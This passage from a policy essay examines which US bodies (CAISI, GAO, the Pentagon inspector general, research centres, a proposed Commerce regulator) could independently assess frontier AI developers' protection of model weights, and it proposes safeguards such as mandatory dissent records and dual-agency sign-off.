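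| CAISI | Not for the military | Commerce secretary and, increasingly, the White House | Strong on testing models | Voluntary agreements | None |
| Federally funded research centre | No | The agency that sponsors it, often the Pentagon | Strong, with cleared staff | Whatever its sponsor arranges | None |
| Private auditor | No, but the vendor usually pays it | Its owners | Varies | Good, if the vendor invites it | Can refuse a certificate |
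| Pentagon inspector general | Its department does | President and Congress | Mostly general auditors | Can subpoena documents | None |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | No | Congress | Auditors and some technologists | Mainly records tied to a contract | None |

GAO is the most independent of the buyer. It works for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. But it can generally examine only those contractor records connected with the contract, which may exclude records about the research cluster.

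The Pentagon's inspector general can demand more documents but has a less secure job. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies. The defence secretary can also halt an audit that touches certain secrets, though he must give Congress his reasons. Both GAO and the inspector general are probably more useful for checking an assessor than for replacing one. An auditor who knows little about AI can still ask for the Pentagon's file on a vendor, see whether anyone inspected how the vendor protects its model weights, and check whether the findings support the approval.

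A separate office within the Pentagon would have staff with security clearances and access to companies through their contracts, but it would be vulnerable to the defense secretary. Secretary Hegseth cut most of the posts in the Pentagon's testing office with a single order, even though that office also reports to Congress. Congress could protect a new office by setting a minimum staff level in law.

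Private security firms already test companies' defences, and a vendor could let one in now. But a firm paid by the vendor it assesses has a conflict of interest, as did the two firms that Microsoft hired to assess GCC High. The Gujarat trial suggests a remedy, in which vendors pay into a common fund and someone else assigns the auditors. If the Pentagon assigned them, though, its own interest as a buyer would again be a problem. Private auditors also tend to lack classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break in, so they are probably better at judging whether a company meets RAND's SL3 than whether it meets SL4 or SL5.

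### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI already has agreements with the main developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI tests models before and after release and has completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

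All of this is about what models can do. The announcement does not mention inspecting the networks, buildings or staff that protect a developer's weights. It does promise "targeted research" to improve AI security, which could include some work on theft. The agreements may also cover more than the announcement does.

Testing could even add slightly to the risk. Installing a model on government computers for a classified test creates another copy to guard, possibly without the safeguards that would hinder a thief. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models may attract attackers.

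CAISI's independence has shrunk over 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The May announcement was removed from CAISI's website within days at the White House's request, according to Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August. The White House reportedly said the announcement would conflict with a coming executive order. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

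By the autumn CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

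Moving closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money, as some people expect. It has little of either now, with roughly 30 staff and about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan. But the president also wants agencies to adopt the models quickly, so CAISI could face the same pressures as a buyer even if it bought nothing.

CAISI has faced a different kind of pressure before. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that xAI signed an agreement with CAISI's predecessor while Musk's cost-cutting team was threatening the office. The staff were bracing for cuts by Musk, who owned a company they were supposed to test. The office was still operating when Axios published the story in March 2025, partly because Congress and much of the industry supported it.

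### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives national security agencies the leading role in judging new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) in charge of a new review process. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

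The process starts with classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before attackers get the model. The government helps choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

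Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency, the NSA, in the lead. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a plan that went further, in which the Pentagon would safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Under either arrangement, part of the largest buyer judges the products. The order's choice is easier to defend because the NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks and the question is mostly technical.

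The other agencies are also in a poor position to challenge the NSA. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the current administration, and the Treasury lacks expertise in AI risk, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The order's tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well the developer guards the model. The order mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft. It also requires suitable cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for the government's access to a covered model, but it sets no conditions for the developer's own copies.

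Still, the list of covered models could be useful for weight security, because a foreign state would especially want to steal a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. Section 1513 directs the defence secretary to set the strictest requirements for systems that would attract such thieves, and the secretary could use the NSA's list to identify them. Both decisions would come from the same department, but the NSA would at least have made its list without knowing which vendor would find the requirements hardest to meet.

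### The June order against Anthropic

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department showed how much power a civilian agency can have over a developer. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even an employee in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The licence requirement followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models.

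On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos. It ended the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive*, 2026).

Several cabinet members, advisers and business leaders competed to influence the decision, which was not a careful verdict by independent experts. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to the Treasury secretary, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon had a motive to care about security, but its cloud division was also among the companies that joined the Pentagon's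 classified networks in May.

The department did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. The administration's allies deny this, and an outsider can't tell who is right without the evidence. The case is also weak evidence of how the department would treat a favoured vendor, because the administration had already punished Anthropic once.

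The order concerned access to a working model, and Mayer Brown thinks it was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule controlled exports of weights, but the administration has chosen not to enforce it.

Export controls are poorly suited to preventing theft, because they can stop a company from sending its weights abroad, but a spy who copies the weights would ignore them. An assessor of weight security would need a different power, such as being able to order a company to reduce the number of people who can copy a model and then check that it has done so.

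### Rules agreed in private

The executive order left the details of its voluntary framework to later talks. The White House discussed them with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish the result, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Only participating companies may see the framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August but still had not released it.

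Google, OpenAI and Nvidia agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology giants pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing" while the secret safety measures were being developed. The government was deciding how to examine these companies while also buying from them, and competitors, Congress and the public could not read the terms. This doesn't show that anyone traded a softer test for a contract.

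There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the tests were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the government most. Semafor offered a simpler explanation, that there was little to hide because the framework was still undeveloped. None of these reasons applies to the basic facts, which the White House could publish without helping spies: who assesses a company, whether the review includes its weights, and what happens if the company fails.

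### A research centre with a Pentagon sponsor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The article proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, for the government under long-term agreements. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do with FedRAMP's reviews. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which the executive order does not define.

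The centres would bring cleared staff, secure buildings and cybersecurity experience. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation argues that they therefore have no stake in the result.

That is true of their relationship with the developers, but the centres it names also work under Pentagon contracts. The federation presents this as an advantage because it would keep costs down. But if the Pentagon wants a model soon, a centre that keeps finding faults may worry about its next contract. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments suggest that its staff could also favour the Pentagon without noticing.

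This worry has limits. A sponsor normally commits itself for up to five years at a time, so a centre is less exposed than a consultant who needs new work every few months. The government also created these centres partly to get objective advice, and a centre known for telling its sponsor what it wants to hear would be less useful to the next secretary. But the Pentagon would also write the assignment. If it asked only about a model's hacking ability, even a centre unafraid of displeasing the Pentagon would not inspect the research cluster.

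A different sponsor would help. The Department of Energy funds most of its national laboratories in the same way, and the laboratories have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. But the department has its own interest in AI companies, because it has a supercomputing agreement with them and wants their models for its research. Congress could instead pay for the reviews from a separate budget and have the centre send its findings to the armed services committees and the Pentagon on the same day. The sponsor could still disagree with a finding but would find it hard to suppress.

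### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Mitch and colleagues at RAND have a more ambitious proposal. Under the strictest of the schemes they compare, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would have to register the models and submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit, government hackers would try to break in, and the law would protect employees who reported problems. The institute could order corrections, fine a company, suspend its operations or publicly name it for breaking the rules.

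This is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses model weights. Its aims include preventing theft and protecting against foreign states, and it would apply whether or not a company sold to the government. The Pentagon could not weaken the standard to speed up a purchase.

The price would be high. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to be the most expensive for the industry, and it needs a law that Congress has not passed. They also considered an industry body that would certify its own members. It would be cheaper and could use the companies' expertise, but they rate the security it would achieve as medium-low, because it might have to go easy on companies to get them to join. (RAND has ties of its own, since it runs research centres for the Pentagon, but gifts and its own income paid for this study.)

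A regulator in the Commerce Department would also have conflicts of interest. The department's main job is to promote economic growth, and strict security can slow an industry down. The president can fire the department's secretary at any time, so the White House could remove an unwelcome director as quickly as it removed Burns.

Congress is considering smaller steps. Transformer describes a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would put CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A larger draft bill would have CAISI license private bodies to audit developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice, so they could learn that their model weights were poorly protected and do nothing. Some lawmakers have talked about moving CAISI to the Pentagon, which would give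 it more knowledge of the threat but make it part of a department that buys from the companies it judges.

### Britain's institute and its host

Britain already has an assessor inside a department that promotes AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The same department signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 to look for uses of their models in public services. Although these were statements of intent rather than purchases, a minister who has publicly announced such a partnership alongside a company's chief executive has some reason to hope that the institute finds nothing alarming.

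The institute shows little sign of having been lenient with its host's partners. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This difference may be due more to resources than to how the two governments are organised, since the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The institute also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

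The adoption agreements may have helped the institute get technical information from the companies. OpenAI also promised in its agreement to share more of it, so the department used its promotional role to get access for its testers. A regulator that the companies distrusted might not have got that access.

This is only a mild test of whether a host's interests affect an assessor. The institute can't block a release, so a critical finding does the department little harm. Most of its published findings are also about how people can get around a model's safeguards. Inspecting an American company's research cluster would be much more intrusive, and a British agency has no obvious way to require it.

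### Why the buyer should stay involved

Federal agencies would be hard to replace entirely because of their expertise and their leverage over vendors. Some of what the NSA knows about foreign hackers is too secret to give to a private auditor, and the Pentagon already has cleared staff and secure buildings. Agencies can also change a vendor's contract faster than Congress can act.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, and help it vet staff and strengthen data centres. Such help comes closer to protecting model weights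 than any review the Pentagon carries out when it buys a model. RAND expected companies to need this kind of help before they could reach SL5.

The same memorandum gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can adopt the newest models rapidly. Officials therefore have orders both to adopt the models and to help secure them, with the same deadline. Helping may also create a new conflict of interest, because if the NSA designs a company's defences and later judges them, it is judging its own work and may not want to find that a foreign intelligence service got through.

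Whether the buyer or an outsider should judge a vendor's security depends on how much the buyer knows and how much its interest distorts what it reports. Suppose a vendor has a serious weakness. The buyer's experts would find it 80% of the time but report it plainly in only half of those cases, so they would give a clear warning 40% of the time. An outsider without secret intelligence would find it only 50% of the time but report it in 95% of those cases, giving a warning 47.5% of the time, slightly more often than the buyer. The buyer would do better than the outsider if it reported more than about 59% of what it found.

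These figures are invented, but they suggest that a third arrangement, in which the buyer shares what it knows and an outsider writes the report, should do better than both. If the NSA's briefing raised the outsider's chance of finding the weakness to 70%, the warning would get through 66.5% of the time.

### Safeguards that keep the buyer

The Pentagon could separate its findings from its decisions. One official would report how easily a foreign state could steal the weights, and another, who wants the product, would decide whether to accept the risk. An ATO already works roughly like this for the government's data. This arrangement would work better if the first official did not depend on the second for promotion and the second could not edit the report. The Pentagon had a rule that an intelligence official should assess supply-chain risks, but Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic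 himself. Congress could make such a rule harder to ignore by invalidating any approval or ban that lacks the required official's signature.

The report should have a compulsory entry on the theft of model weights, even if the official can only write "not examined". This wouldn't require an inspection, but an official who approved the vendor would have to sign below those words. A later investigator could also tell whether the official had skipped the question or reached a favourable finding.

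Assessors who disagree could be given the right to record their dissent in the file. GSA's AI team and Johnson's staff wrote down their concerns about Grok, but there is no public sign that anyone had to answer them. A dissent would have more effect if the deciding official had to reply in writing and a copy went automatically to the inspector general. Some staff would still keep quiet to protect their careers, probably more of them in a department whose leaders call testing a barrier. A few others might object to everything to protect themselves.

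The GCC High case shows why a review should come before deployment, while refusing is still easy. Inspectors could visit the company during the executive order's 30-day access period and the 30 days that Hegseth's memo allows after public release, which gives them about 60 days even if the release immediately follows the access period. To guard against theft, though, the first inspection should happen before a big training run rather than wait for a sale, because a spy can steal a model as soon as training produces something valuable.

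Agencies could also explain their waivers, and NSPM-11 offers a decent model. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. The head of the agency must personally report each exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. A waiver for weak protection of model weights could have the same time limit and require the same personal report. But those advisers work for a president who wants rapid adoption of AI, so a congressional committee should get the report as well.

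The Pentagon could publish the number of waivers, who signed them, when they expire and a general reason, and send the details to the congressional committees in secret. Publishing the details would be a mistake, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose where to attack. The published information would still reveal some patterns that are now hidden. If one vendor had received six waivers in a year and its rivals none, Congress would know to examine that vendor's waivers.

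The strongest of these safeguards is to require a second agency's consent. Suppose the buyer would approve a vendor with weak security 60% of the time, and a second agency would do so 30% of the time. If they judge independently and both must agree, the vendor is approved 18% of the time. The second review also makes approval harder for vendors with good security. If the buyer would approve such a vendor 95% of the time and the second agency 90%, the vendor passes 85.5% of the time and otherwise has to argue its case.

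The improvement depends on the two agencies being independent. If one White House official can press both of them, the second may simply follow the first, and the weak vendor is back to 60%. CAISI might have been a reasonable choice for the second signature in early 2026, but it would be a weaker one if its leaders worked in the White House. The Energy Department would bring more skill, but it would also want to use the models itself.

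Someone also has to decide what happens when the two agencies disagree. If the buyer can go ahead after a fixed delay, it may just wait it out. If the second agency can block a model indefinitely, it could deprive the armed forces of something they urgently need without bearing the consequences. A reasonable compromise would let the defence secretary overrule a refusal, but only by signing a statement that quotes the second agency's finding and sending it to Congress before the model goes into use.
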